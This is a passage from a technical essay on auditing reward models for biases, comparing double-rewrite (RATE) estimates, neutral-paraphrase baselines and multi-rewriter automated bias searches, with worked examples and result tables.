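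In the single rewrite, the second bracket is B(x, ξ) − B(x, ξ′), where ξ belongs to the original and ξ′ to the rewrite. If the originals have typos and the rewrites have none, this difference does not average to zero. Correcting typos makes the attribute look better when the rewriter adds it and worse when the rewriter removes it.

It follows that a single rewrite is sometimes enough. If half the completions have the attribute and the auditor edits in both directions, the rewriter's own contribution cancels from the ATE. Under the two assumptions, the remaining error is

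single-rewrite ATE − true ATE = ½ · (E[B | W = 1] − E[B | W = 0]),

where both averages are over the original texts. This is zero if typos and the like are equally common in the two groups. If they are not, the second rewrite is worth paying for.

### Typos and first letters

The first test uses an attribute that should not affect the reward, which is whether a film review starts with a vowel. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel by swapping letters.

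One review with typos scores −7.6. Its first rewrite scores −5.6, and so does the rewrite of that rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct.

Their appendix includes four more reviews of this kind, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM, whose scale is much narrower. The single rewrite gives an average of −0.018 over the four, and the double rewrite gives +0.0001. In one of them, the rewriter corrected only the opening sentence and left the rest full of errors such as "aMny ealry reviewers". The leftover errors did no harm because they were in both rewrites.

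The same examples show a weakness in the test. In two of the four, the rewriter failed to change the attribute. "Up until the last 20 minutes" became "Until the last 20 minutes", which still starts with a vowel, and "In the tilte" became "In the title". The double rewrite then compares two clean texts that both start with a vowel, so it would give an estimate close to zero even if the first letter strongly affected the reward model's scores. This means a rewriter that leaves the attribute unchanged can pass the test when the correct answer is zero. Auditors should therefore check that the rewriter switched the attribute before they trust a small estimate.

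### Length and sentiment

The second test concerns length. Reber and colleagues' reward model was a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to classify text as positive or negative. Because this classifier is very accurate, they assumed that the true effect of a review's length on its score is close to zero.

They then built eleven datasets from the same collection of film reviews. In the first, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones were long. The share of long reviews rose in steps among the positive ones and fell among the negative ones, until in the last dataset every positive review was long and every negative review was short. The sample size was 9,374 for every dataset according to their main text, but the counts in the appendix add up to 9,148.

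The naive estimate of the effect of length grew with each step. In the last dataset, comparing long reviews with short ones is the same as comparing positive with negative ones, so the naive estimate measures only the classifier's response to sentiment. The RATE estimate stayed close to zero throughout. This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not make reviews more positive when it lengthened them, since the classifier would have detected that.

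A companion test used ArmoRM and 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, complexity and three other qualities. The attribute was helpfulness, and the correlated quality was complexity. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, but it should be positive and should not depend on how the researchers sampled the data. The naive estimate rose as they strengthened the correlation. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate changed less than the single-rewrite one.

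These results show that RATE is not misled by correlations in the dataset, but not that it isolates the attribute, because an estimate that is wrong by the same amount in every dataset is also constant. A sentiment classifier is also an unusually easy reward model to test, because the content added by lengthening a review should not raise the classifier's score. An ordinary reward model may well reward added content, and neither test with a known answer covers that case.

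### Length bias in public reward models

Reber and colleagues next compared the naive estimator with RATE on three public reward models, using film reviews, HelpSteer answers and ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. They divided each effect by the spread of the scores to compare models with different scales.

FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 had a reputation for favouring long answers. The naive estimator showed a larger length bias in it than RATE did, and the RATE paper concluded that earlier evaluations may have overreported the bias because of correlations in the data. NCSOFT had built another model, OffsetBias, to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including this one. RATE indicated that the correction had removed the length bias, but that OffsetBias now penalised complexity. ArmoRM showed little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

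The claim that part of the naive figure for FsfairX was an artefact is well supported, because the semi-synthetic tests show how easily a correlation can inflate the naive estimator. It is less clear what the smaller figure measures. GPT-4o and the people who wrote the dataset's long answers produce different versions of the treatment, so the two estimates could differ even if the dataset had no misleading correlations.

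On real data too, Reber and colleagues found that using one rewrite or two gave drastically different values of the ATE, ATT and ATU for length on ELI5. Their appendix shows eight randomly chosen ELI5 examples. With one rewrite, the longer text scores higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average. With two, it scores higher in five, and the average difference across all eight is 0.002. Eight examples are far too few to estimate the bias, but they show that most of an apparent preference for length can disappear once both texts are in GPT-4o's style.

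### Two invented cases

RATE can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. The simplest case is one where the intended change always brings another with it.

Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 for a few extra facts and nothing for length itself. The rewriter adds those facts whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. A short answer scoring 2.0 becomes a long answer scoring 3.0, then a short one scoring 2.0 again. RATE therefore estimates the effect of length as +1.0, and the result is the same starting from a long answer. More rewrites would not help, because each one changes the facts along with the length.

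The first assumption fails here. The facts have in effect become part of W, since they are not in Z (rewriting changes them) or in ξ (they depend on the direction of the edit). The +1.0 is therefore not evidence that the reward model rewards padding.

The other case violates the second assumption. Suppose an attribute adds 1 point to the reward in text without typos and nothing in text with typos, and typos have no other effect on the reward. Half the original completions have typos, so the true average effect is 0.5. But the first rewrite corrects all the typos, so RATE compares only clean texts and gives 1.0. That would be correct for a chatbot that never makes typos, but the ATE is supposed to describe the completions in the dataset.

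The table also includes an idealised form of the vowel test, in which typos lower the score by 2 points and occur in exactly the reviews that start with a vowel. In every row, half the completions have the attribute. In the second row, the extra facts appear in all the long originals and none of the short ones. In the third row, typos are equally common with and without the attribute.

| Invented case | True effect | Naive | Single rewrite | RATE |
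|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos accompany the attribute | 0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Facts come with length | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| The attribute counts only in clean text | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.75 | +1.0 |

The naive estimator is right in the last row because nothing else in that dataset is correlated with the attribute. RATE removes incidental changes that the rewriter makes in both directions but leaves entailed changes in the result, so it is not simply a better version of the naive estimator.

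Inferred changes also remain in RATE's result. In the example of the casual medical answer, any loss of apparent reliability appears and disappears with the casual tone, so RATE counts all of it as an effect of tone.

### Does the second rewrite err like the first?

Even for incidental changes, RATE depends on the first and second rewrites having the same errors on average. Suppose that every rewrite polishes the text a little more, which adds 0.3 to the score, and that length has no effect. A short answer scoring 1.0 rises to 1.3 when the rewriter lengthens it and to 1.6 when the rewriter shortens it again, so RATE estimates the effect of length as 1.3 − 1.6 = −0.3. If the original is long, the estimate is +0.3. The two errors cancel in the ATE if the groups are the same size, but the ATT and ATU are both wrong. The aluminium foil answer, with scores of 0.079, 0.095 and 0.104, fits this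 pattern, although a single answer cannot establish it.

Research on repeated rewriting gives RATE partial support. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase the same text fifteen times in a row. After several rounds, the texts settled into alternating between two similar forms, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two steps before. The researchers also measured how easily a model could reconstruct each text from its successor. This was hard at first, when the model was moving away from human writing, but quickly became easier. The first rewrite therefore probably makes the largest and least reversible change, which is why RATE leaves the human original out of its comparison. But RATE uses only the first two rewrites, and the texts in this study took longer than that to settle.

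In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran longer chains of 50 rewrites, starting from 20 human-written texts. They compared toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length after the first rewrite with those later in the chain, and often found significant differences. The drift was weaker when the model rephrased the text than when it continued it or took inspiration from it, and an auditor's instruction is closer to rephrasing. Neither study switched an attribute on and off, so neither tests RATE directly. An auditor could test it directly by adding a third rewrite. For a short original, the first and third rewrites are both long, and their average scores should be equal if RATE's first assumption holds.

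Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that some errors depend on direction. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, they asked language models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary range or length, and measured all four with fixed formulas. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B for a harder text without mentioning formality, the text usually became more formal too. The formulas don't require this, since a text can be hard to read and informal. The model also had a higher median error when asked to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions (0.535) than in the same direction (0.404). Telling a smaller Llama model to change nothing else did not solve the problem.

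If making a text easier to read also makes it less formal, a RATE audit of reading difficulty would include a reward for formality. The change in formality is incidental, because a better rewriter could avoid it, but it does not cancel out between the two rewrites. Auditors who suspect such a side effect can measure it in both rewrites, as Chang and colleagues did, and see whether it depends on the direction of the rewrite.

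### What a round trip loses

Removing an attribute can also delete content that the rewriter can't restore. A HelpSteer user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer listed five, with details such as chart positions. When told to make the answer less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When told to make that version more helpful, it offered songs the user "might enjoy exploring" but didn't list any. ArmoRM scored the original 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore +0.043 with a single rewrite, which compares the original with the first rewrite, and +0.009 with a double rewrite, which compares the second rewrite with the first.

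The double rewrite is the worse estimate here because it compares two answers without songs, the second of which hardly anyone would call helpful. The rewriter also never saw the user's question. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to matter more for helpfulness than for length or sentiment. In another of their examples, a summary of treatments for anxiety became "There are pills and talking." When the rewriter tried to restore the summary, it asked the user for more details, and the result scored even lower. Across the eight answers labelled helpful that the appendix prints, the single rewrite gives an average of +0.038 and the double rewrite +0.001. This small sample suggests that RATE can badly understate the effect of an attribute that consists mostly of information.

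When the attribute is length, the second rewrite may overshoot the original. In one example, an ELI5 answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching has about 70 words and scores 0.113. The longer rewrite has about 115 words and scores 0.127, and the shortened version of that rewrite has about 55 words and scores 0.138. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore favours the longer text by 0.013, while comparing the two rewrites favours the shorter one by 0.011. The second rewrite changed the length more than the first did, and it also tightened the prose. RATE treats length as either long or short, so it does not account for the difference in size between the two edits.

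In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives a pair of edits in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and then merging it again. On a scale where 100 is a perfect reconstruction, GPT-4o scored 45.6 after one such pair, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, scored 96.8. Their documents were several thousand tokens long and came with irrelevant material, so GPT-4o probably loses much less when it rewrites a short answer. Still, the gap between the models is a good reason to repeat older RATE audits with a newer rewriter.

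RATE does not need a perfect reconstruction, however. In the vowel test, the rewrite of the rewrite was useful precisely because the typos did not come back. A perfect reconstruction also doesn't prove that the first edit made the intended change. Laban and colleagues had to check that their models really attempted each edit, since a model that changes nothing gets a perfect score. GPT-4o appears to have changed nothing in one case in the RATE data, when asked to make an answer about Jesus and the woman at the well less helpful. All three versions scored 0.15391, which RATE records as an effect of zero.

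### Later alternatives

*RewardExplainer*, published in September 2026, cites RATE and objects to a different part of the method, which is that the auditor must choose an attribute beforehand. It argues that labels such as "helpfulness" may be too coarse to describe what a reward model responds to. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to compare two answers with different scores and propose specific behaviours that might explain the gap. To test a proposal, a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

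Testing each proposal in both directions is another way to deal with polish. If a behaviour itself has no effect on the score but rewriting improves the prose, adding and removing the behaviour both raise the score, and the proposal fails. With FsfairX as the reward model, 65.3% of the proposals from the most successful explainer raised the score when the rewriter added the behaviour, but only 48.4% passed in both directions. About a quarter of the proposals that passed the first edit therefore failed the reverse one. Polish may explain some of these failures, but the reward model may also respond differently to the behaviour in the two answers.

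The test in both directions does not assume that errors cancel exactly, but it only gives a pass or a fail, whereas RATE estimates the size of an effect. It can also reject a real but weak preference, if the reward model favours the rewriter's polish more than the behaviour the rewriter removed. It has the same problem with entailed changes, because if longer answers always contain more facts, "being longer" passes in both directions even if the reward model rewards only the facts.

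*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that judge answers, does not assume that rewriting errors cancel. It uses pairs of rewrites to find out which irrelevant properties sway a judge, and its mathematics includes separate error terms for accidental changes to the quality being judged and for other unintended changes. The error in the result is at most proportional to the total size of these terms divided by the strength of the intended change. Rewrites therefore don't have to be perfect, as long as their side effects are small compared with the intended change. This standard is harder to meet when the bias is weak, because the same unintended changes then make up a larger share of the difference in scores.

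## Comparison with edits that should not matter

Double rewriting cancels an edit's side effects without measuring them. An auditor can measure them by making a neutral edit, which should not affect the score, and checking how much the score changes. A neutral edit rewords the text but keeps its meaning, including the attribute. If it changes the score as much as the edit under test, the audit has found no evidence about the attribute.

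Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) worked out this method in detail in *Compared to What?*. They tested language models' answers to questions, so their numbers do not measure any reward model's biases. With some changes, their design also works for reward scores.

Their opening example uses 919 questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, each about a patient whose gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis. When they swapped the patient's gender, an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1% of its answers. Chance could easily explain the difference, but without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% would look like gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases. This 1.4-point difference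 was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but it is far smaller than the 7.4% that an audit without a comparison would have reported.

### Matching the size of the edit

Bigger rewordings change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical texts to different degrees, and as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. A gender swap that changes three words should therefore be compared with a paraphrase that changes about three words. They built a matched paraphrase for each text as follows:

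1. Count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions in the edit under test, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the result, tell GPT-5.2 how far off it was, and try again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
4. If no attempt is close enough, keep the closest one that does not exceed the target.

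In one 58-token message about arm pain, the gender swap and the matched paraphrase each changed one token. The paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

They also tried a simpler baseline, which adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of the text, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This is easy to do, but the added sentence stays the same size however large the edit under test is. Rewriting patients' messages in colourful language had significant effects on both models they tested when compared with the fixed sentence, but only on the smaller model when compared with a matched paraphrase. Much of the apparent effect was probably due to the size of the edit.

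Matching works well for small edits but badly for large ones. Among 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 got a paraphrase within the tolerance, and the paraphrases for the rest fell short by 27 percentage points on average. The colourful version of the arm-pain message required 222 token changes, but the best paraphrase had only 142. Even that paraphrase was not quite neutral, because GPT-5.2 had added details such as the pain being "more of an ache than a sharp stab". Auditors who lengthen answers will often face this problem.

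### Why flip rates miss effects

The share of changed answers, or flip rate, ignores any change that leaves the most likely answer in place. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For answer probabilities P before the edit and Q after it,

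JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)] + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂[Q(k) / M(k)],

where k runs over the possible answers and M is the average of P and Q. The JSD is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if they have no answer in common. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 it is about 0.02.

Each text i gives two divergences, one for the edit under test and one for its neutral edit. The test is whether the average of

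Δᵢ = JSD(original, edit under test) − JSD(original, neutral edit)

is above zero. Comparing the two edits on the same text removes much of the variation between texts. In simulations with effects of known size, the JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

The JSD shows how far the probabilities moved, but not in which direction. For direction, Yang and colleagues used a regression. Let d be +1 when the edit makes a person female and −1 when it makes a person male, and let y be the log-odds of some answer, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Then

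y(edit under test) − y(neutral edit) = β · d + error.

When equal numbers of edits go in each direction, the estimate of β is half the difference between the two average shifts, so any effect common to both directions cancels.

### What survived the comparison

The table gives the results on three datasets against matched paraphrases.

| Dataset | Texts | Edits under test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
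| MedPerturb | 100 | Swapping or removing gender, uncertain language, colourful language | 5 of 120 tests significant |
| DiscrimEval | 70 | 14 changes of gender, race or age | 0 of 14 changes significant |
| Bias-in-Bios | 4,472 | Swapping gender | Clear effect, about −0.5 log-odds |

MedPerturb contains patient cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Its creators had concluded that gender and style influence language models more than they influence human experts. The 120 tests combine four edits, three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures. All five significant results were for colourful language on the smaller model, and they cover only two questions because several measures detected the same effect. Some of the matched paraphrases for colourful language changed the text too little, which exaggerates the effect. Yang and colleagues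 doubt that this explains the results, because half of those paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

For Bias-in-Bios, two Qwen3 models classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. In the larger model, this edit flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The log-odds were usually so far from zero that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer, so an auditor who looked only at flips might have dismissed the bias.

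The DiscrimEval result is harder to interpret because the tests ignored the direction of each shift. The dataset describes decisions about a person, and each edit changes the age, gender or race of a white 60-year-old man. In the larger Llama model, making the person Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 changes moved the answers significantly further than a paraphrase did. Suppose an edit raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. The shifts are equally large, so a test of size may well find no difference, even though only the edit has an effect on average. Yang and colleagues did not use their regression here, because each change compares a category with one reference profile. Their result therefore leaves open whether the model consistently favours some groups.

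### Controls and sampling noise

A strict test might reject every effect, even real ones, so Yang and colleagues included a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, both at least 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. For a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures found no effect and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046), which is not surprising across five tests. The positive control is very easy to pass, so Bias-in-Bios is better evidence that the method can detect a subtle effect.

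They also tested whether the model's own randomness would be a sufficient baseline. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so they sampled ten answers to every prompt. In 14 of MedPerturb's 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than resampling did. Twelve of those 14 effects were not significant when compared with matched paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is more demanding in other ways too, so the choice of baseline may not explain all twelve.

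Sampling noise is an even weaker standard for most reward models. A model that computes its score from its final internal state gives the same text the same score every time, so any change in score would exceed the noise.

### How reward models respond to rewording

Neutral edits are worth making only if rewording also changes reward scores, and there is good evidence that it does. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered pairs of answers from a standard benchmark in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, and scored them with ten leading reward models. When Llama-3-70B paraphrased the prompt and both answers, the reward models preferred the right answer less often, by about 8 to 16 percentage points. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the rate fell from 91% to 75%.

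Deleting a letter from 30% of the words lowered the same model's accuracy only to 88%. Paraphrasing may lower accuracy more because it reduces the differences in style that the reward model had been using to tell the two answers apart. It may also have changed the meaning of some answers without being noticed, since Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand.

Scores can also change a lot with little effect on accuracy. If rewording adds 0.25 to the scores of both answers, their order stays the same. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations moved the scores a lot but hardly affected accuracy. A shared shift like this can bias a single-rewrite audit.

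In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each of 26 reward models gave to the better answer before and after an alteration, then divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. Replacing key words in the answers with synonyms caused a significant drop in 20 of the 26 models on chat prompts. These included FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM, the three public models in the RATE study, with drops of 0.33, 0.38 and 0.35 standard deviations. Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models may rely on surface wording more than on meaning. But a synonym can be clumsy or slightly wrong, and the answer then deserves a lower score. Across all the alterations, the models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety, so auditors should measure the effect of rewording on the same kind of prompt they use in the audit.

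*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persisted after a language model paraphrased every answer. In that benchmark, the better answer is the one that meets a particular user's requirements, and a good paraphrase doesn't change whether an answer meets them.

Rewording the request can also change the rating. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, asked models that take both images and text to rate how well a robot had followed an instruction. They kept the robot's recorded behaviour fixed and paraphrased the instruction. In 61% of cases, one general-purpose model rated the same behaviour as a failure under one wording and a success under another. For two models trained to score robots, the figure was between 3% and 11%.

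Training can make a reward model steadier. Wu and colleagues added a penalty,

α · [R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ)]²,

where ỹ is a paraphrase of completion y and α sets the strength of the penalty. On ordinary chat prompts, the loss of accuracy from paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 percentage points. On a harder set of chat prompts it barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) describes retraining on variants that a reward model scores inconsistently, with an average gain in robustness of 35% to 45%. Neither method makes a reward model indifferent to wording, so an auditor still needs to measure how much wording matters.

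### An example with reward scores

In an invented example, an auditor tests whether a reward model favours a friendly tone. Scores rise by an average of 0.30 when the rewriter makes plain answers friendly, and by 0.20 when it makes friendly answers plain. The auditor would report a bias towards friendliness after running only the first test, but a bias against it after running only the second.

The auditor then asks the same rewriter to paraphrase the answers without changing their tone, and the scores rise by 0.25. If friendliness is worth a and being rewritten is worth r, the first two results give

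a + r = 0.30

−a + r = 0.20,

so a = 0.05 and r = 0.25. The neutral edit agrees with this value of r. Friendliness accounts for 0.05 and being rewritten for 0.25. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.30 would mean that people choose the friendly answer 57% of the time, while a lead of 0.05 means 51%.

Editing in both directions was enough to find the value of a if friendliness and rewriting have the same effects in both groups of answers. The neutral edit tests this assumption. Suppose it had raised scores by only 0.10. Adding friendliness would then have raised scores by 0.20 more than rewording did, and removing friendliness would also have raised them by 0.10 more. Either the paraphrases polish the text less than the other edits do, or friendliness has different effects in the two groups. An auditor who can edit in only one direction needs the neutral edit to estimate a at all.

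For a single completion y, with y′ the edit under test and y″ the neutral edit, the calculation is

[R(x, y′) − R(x, y)] − [R(x, y″) − R(x, y)] = R(x, y′) − R(x, y″).

The original's score cancels out, as in double rewriting, but here the rewriter rewrites each text only once and never has to restore what it deleted. In the earlier example of the hit songs, the auditor would compare the vague answer with a paraphrase that still listed the songs.

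Auditors should keep the signs of the score changes. In this example, the edits under test move the scores by 0.30 and 0.20, an average of 0.25, which is the same as for the neutral edit. A comparison based on size alone, like the JSD test, would show no effect of friendliness.

### Limits of neutral edits

A null result means the audit could not distinguish the effect of the edit from the effect of rewording. The reward model may still be biased. Suppose the difference between the two rewrites in the friendliness example has a standard deviation of 0.5 across completions. With 100 completions, the standard error is 0.05, as large as the effect, so the audit would probably miss it. With 1,600, the standard error is 0.0125, and the effect would be clear. MedPerturb and DiscrimEval have 100 texts or fewer, which is one reason to read their null results cautiously.

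Paraphrases may also alter the meaning. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes their tests conservative, because a paraphrase that changes the meaning moves the answers further, and the edit being tested must then exceed that larger change. This is true when the test measures only the size of a change. With signed reward scores, a change in meaning can make the edit's estimated effect either too large or too small. If the paraphrases in the friendliness example lost a useful detail worth 0.10, the neutral edit would raise the scores by only 0.15, and adding friendliness would appear to be worth 0.15 instead of 0.05.

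Auditors can screen their paraphrases to reduce this problem. Jeung and colleagues had three language models check each paraphrase and discarded it if any model detected a change in meaning. In a sample of 210, this screen removed 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human checkers had flagged, but also 17 that they had accepted.

Subtracting the effect of a neutral edit removes only the side effects it shares with the edit under test. A rewriter that corrects typos whenever it touches a text will correct them in both versions. Other side effects occur only with a particular edit. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found that tests which state a person's race made language models classify text about White people as negative unusually often. They suspect the wording is responsible, since people write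 "president" far more often than "White president". An ordinary paraphrase contains no such phrase, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of the unusual wording.

Entailed and inferred changes remain in the result for the same reason they do with double rewriting. A neutral paraphrase adds no facts and keeps the original tone, so subtracting its effect doesn't remove the reward a longer answer gets for its added facts or the penalty a casual answer gets for seeming less reliable.

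## Audits that repeat the edit with several rewriters

A rewriter may, for example, tend to add facts when making an answer friendlier, and a neutral edit will not reveal this. Another rewriter may not have the same tendency, so auditors can give several rewriters the same instruction and check whether the scores change by similar amounts.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues repeated the edit with several rewriters at the end of an automated search. They audited Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They used language models to propose attributes, after early attempts with sparse autoencoders had been less fruitful, whereas most auditors begin with an attribute they already suspect.

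### The search loop

A reward model can favour an attribute in one kind of conversation and ignore it in another. When rewriters added list formatting to answers, the Skywork model's score hardly changed on a broad mix of 512 prompts (+0.02), but it rose by 2.30 on 64 requests for how-to guides. Wang and colleagues therefore searched separately within 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, using prompts written by a language model. The search has five steps:

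1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model looks at several scored answers to one prompt and lists features that might explain the scores. It sees the scores reversed, so it believes it is describing bad answers, which steers it towards features that people may dislike. Nobody tells it that the aim is to find biases.
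2. **Rewrite.** A rewriter, gpt-5-mini, adds each proposed attribute to a batch of answers.
3. **Score.** The reward model scores each answer before and after the edit. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acts as a judge and picks the better version.
4. **Select.** The search keeps the attributes that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge.
5. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the loop returns to step 2.

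The main runs tested 320 attributes per topic over five rounds. Wang and colleagues compared this with proposing all 320 at the start, and the five-round search appeared to find more and stronger biases. They ran each version only once, so the comparison is tentative.

The proposer can only suggest features that appear in some of the answers. To measure what it misses, the researchers gave a reward model an artificial preference for bullet lists, section headers or openings such as "Sure". The proposer found the preference most often when many answers had the feature and many lacked it. Mutation can find rarer attributes, as the triple-spacing case below shows.

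The rewriter is instructed to make minimal edits and, by default, to preserve length, style and tone. Factual content is added to that list only in the formatting tests. An edit in the main search could therefore add information without breaking any of the specific rules, although the rewriter also has a general instruction to keep everything else the same.

### The judge's part in the definition

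Wang and colleagues call an attribute a bias if adding it raises the average reward and the judge prefers the edited version less than half the time, counting each tie as half a win. The second condition is needed because a reward model should favour some attributes, such as correctness.

Collateral changes can also affect the result through the judge. In one printed example, the rewriter joined a new clause to a refusal with a stray vertical bar. If the bar lowers the judge's rating but not the reward model's score, the attribute looks more like a bias than it is.

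The judge may also have biases of its own. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an automated search for unknown biases in language models used as judges, and reports high error rates even for powerful models. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, and they removed by hand any candidates they did not think people would dislike. Some of the remaining candidates are debatable, such as suggesting a mental health professional to a conspiracy believer "if the topic is causing distress", which some readers would consider good advice.

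### Three rewriters and a joint test

To save money, Wang and colleagues used only gpt-5-mini during the search. For the final test, on new prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also made the same edits. The three models come from different companies, so Wang and colleagues hoped their edits would have less similar side effects.

They required evidence from at least two of the three. Each rewriter's results give a p-value, and the joint test uses the second smallest:

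joint p = 2 × p₂, where p₁ < p₂ < p₃.

If only one rewriter produces an effect, the attribute's second-smallest p-value across rewriters, p₂, will usually be large and the attribute will fail. An attribute passed if p₂ × 2 × 17 was below 0.01, where 17 is the number of attributes in the final test. For example, adding a checklist for reporting bad behaviour to the police had a p₂ of about 0.000065, so it passed with 0.000065 × 2 × 17 ≈ 0.0022.

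The 17 attributes came from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten attributes passed for both the reward model and the judge, three for the reward model alone, two for the judge alone, and two for neither. The table gives six examples, with the change in reward followed by the judge's win rate in brackets.

| Attribute added | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Passed both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27 (0.02) | +1.20 (0.02) | +1.00 (0.02) | Yes |
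| Uncited quotation from an official or agency | +1.29 (0.18) | +1.24 (0.14) | +1.10 (0.08) | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | +0.96 (0.50) | +0.93 (0.50) | +0.88 (0.50) | No |
| Encouragement to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory | +1.73 (0.32) | +2.08 (0.55) | −0.17 (0.11) | Yes |
| Common mistakes that get wrongdoers caught | +1.87 (0.23) | +1.57 (0.57) | +0.12 (0.21) | Yes |
| Long bullets in a list of TikTok ideas | +6.37 (0.33) | +0.27 (0.18) | +0.99 (0.27) | No |

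The last row shows the benefit of using several rewriters. An auditor with only gpt-5-mini would have reported long bullets as the strongest bias, but with Claude Haiku the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. There are many ways to lengthen a bullet, and the reward model probably gave higher scores for something gpt-5-mini added. Results from different rewriters agree much more closely when the description specifies the wording, as with "Hope this helps!", because the rewriters then have few choices to make.

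Two of the ten successes are weaker than they look. When the edit encouraged the user to gather evidence, the reward model favoured the versions by gpt-5-mini and Claude Haiku, while the judge disliked those by gpt-5-mini and Grok. Two rewriters passed each test, which was enough, but only gpt-5-mini passed both. The same is true of the edit about mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. If the same two rewriters had to pass both tests, eight of the ten biases would remain. For seven of those eight, the 95% confidence intervals point to a bias with all three rewriters.

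The results also favour gpt-5-mini, the rewriter that guided the search. It produced the largest increase in reward of the three rewriters for 12 of the 17 attributes. If the rewriters were interchangeable and the attributes independent, this would happen about once in 500 audits. gpt-5-mini may make bolder edits than the others. But the search also kept attributes that scored well when gpt-5-mini made the edits, including some that scored well because of how it tends to write. Testing on new prompts corrects for chance results on the original prompts, but not for this effect. The other two rewriters therefore give fairer estimates of the size of a bias, and an auditor could avoid the problem by changing rewriters between rounds of the search.

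### Triple spaces

The triple-spacing bias came from the topic of political opinions. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the proposer suggested typos as an attribute. Three mutations later, the search had reached triple spaces:

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
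| 2 | Wider gaps than usual from one word to the next | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

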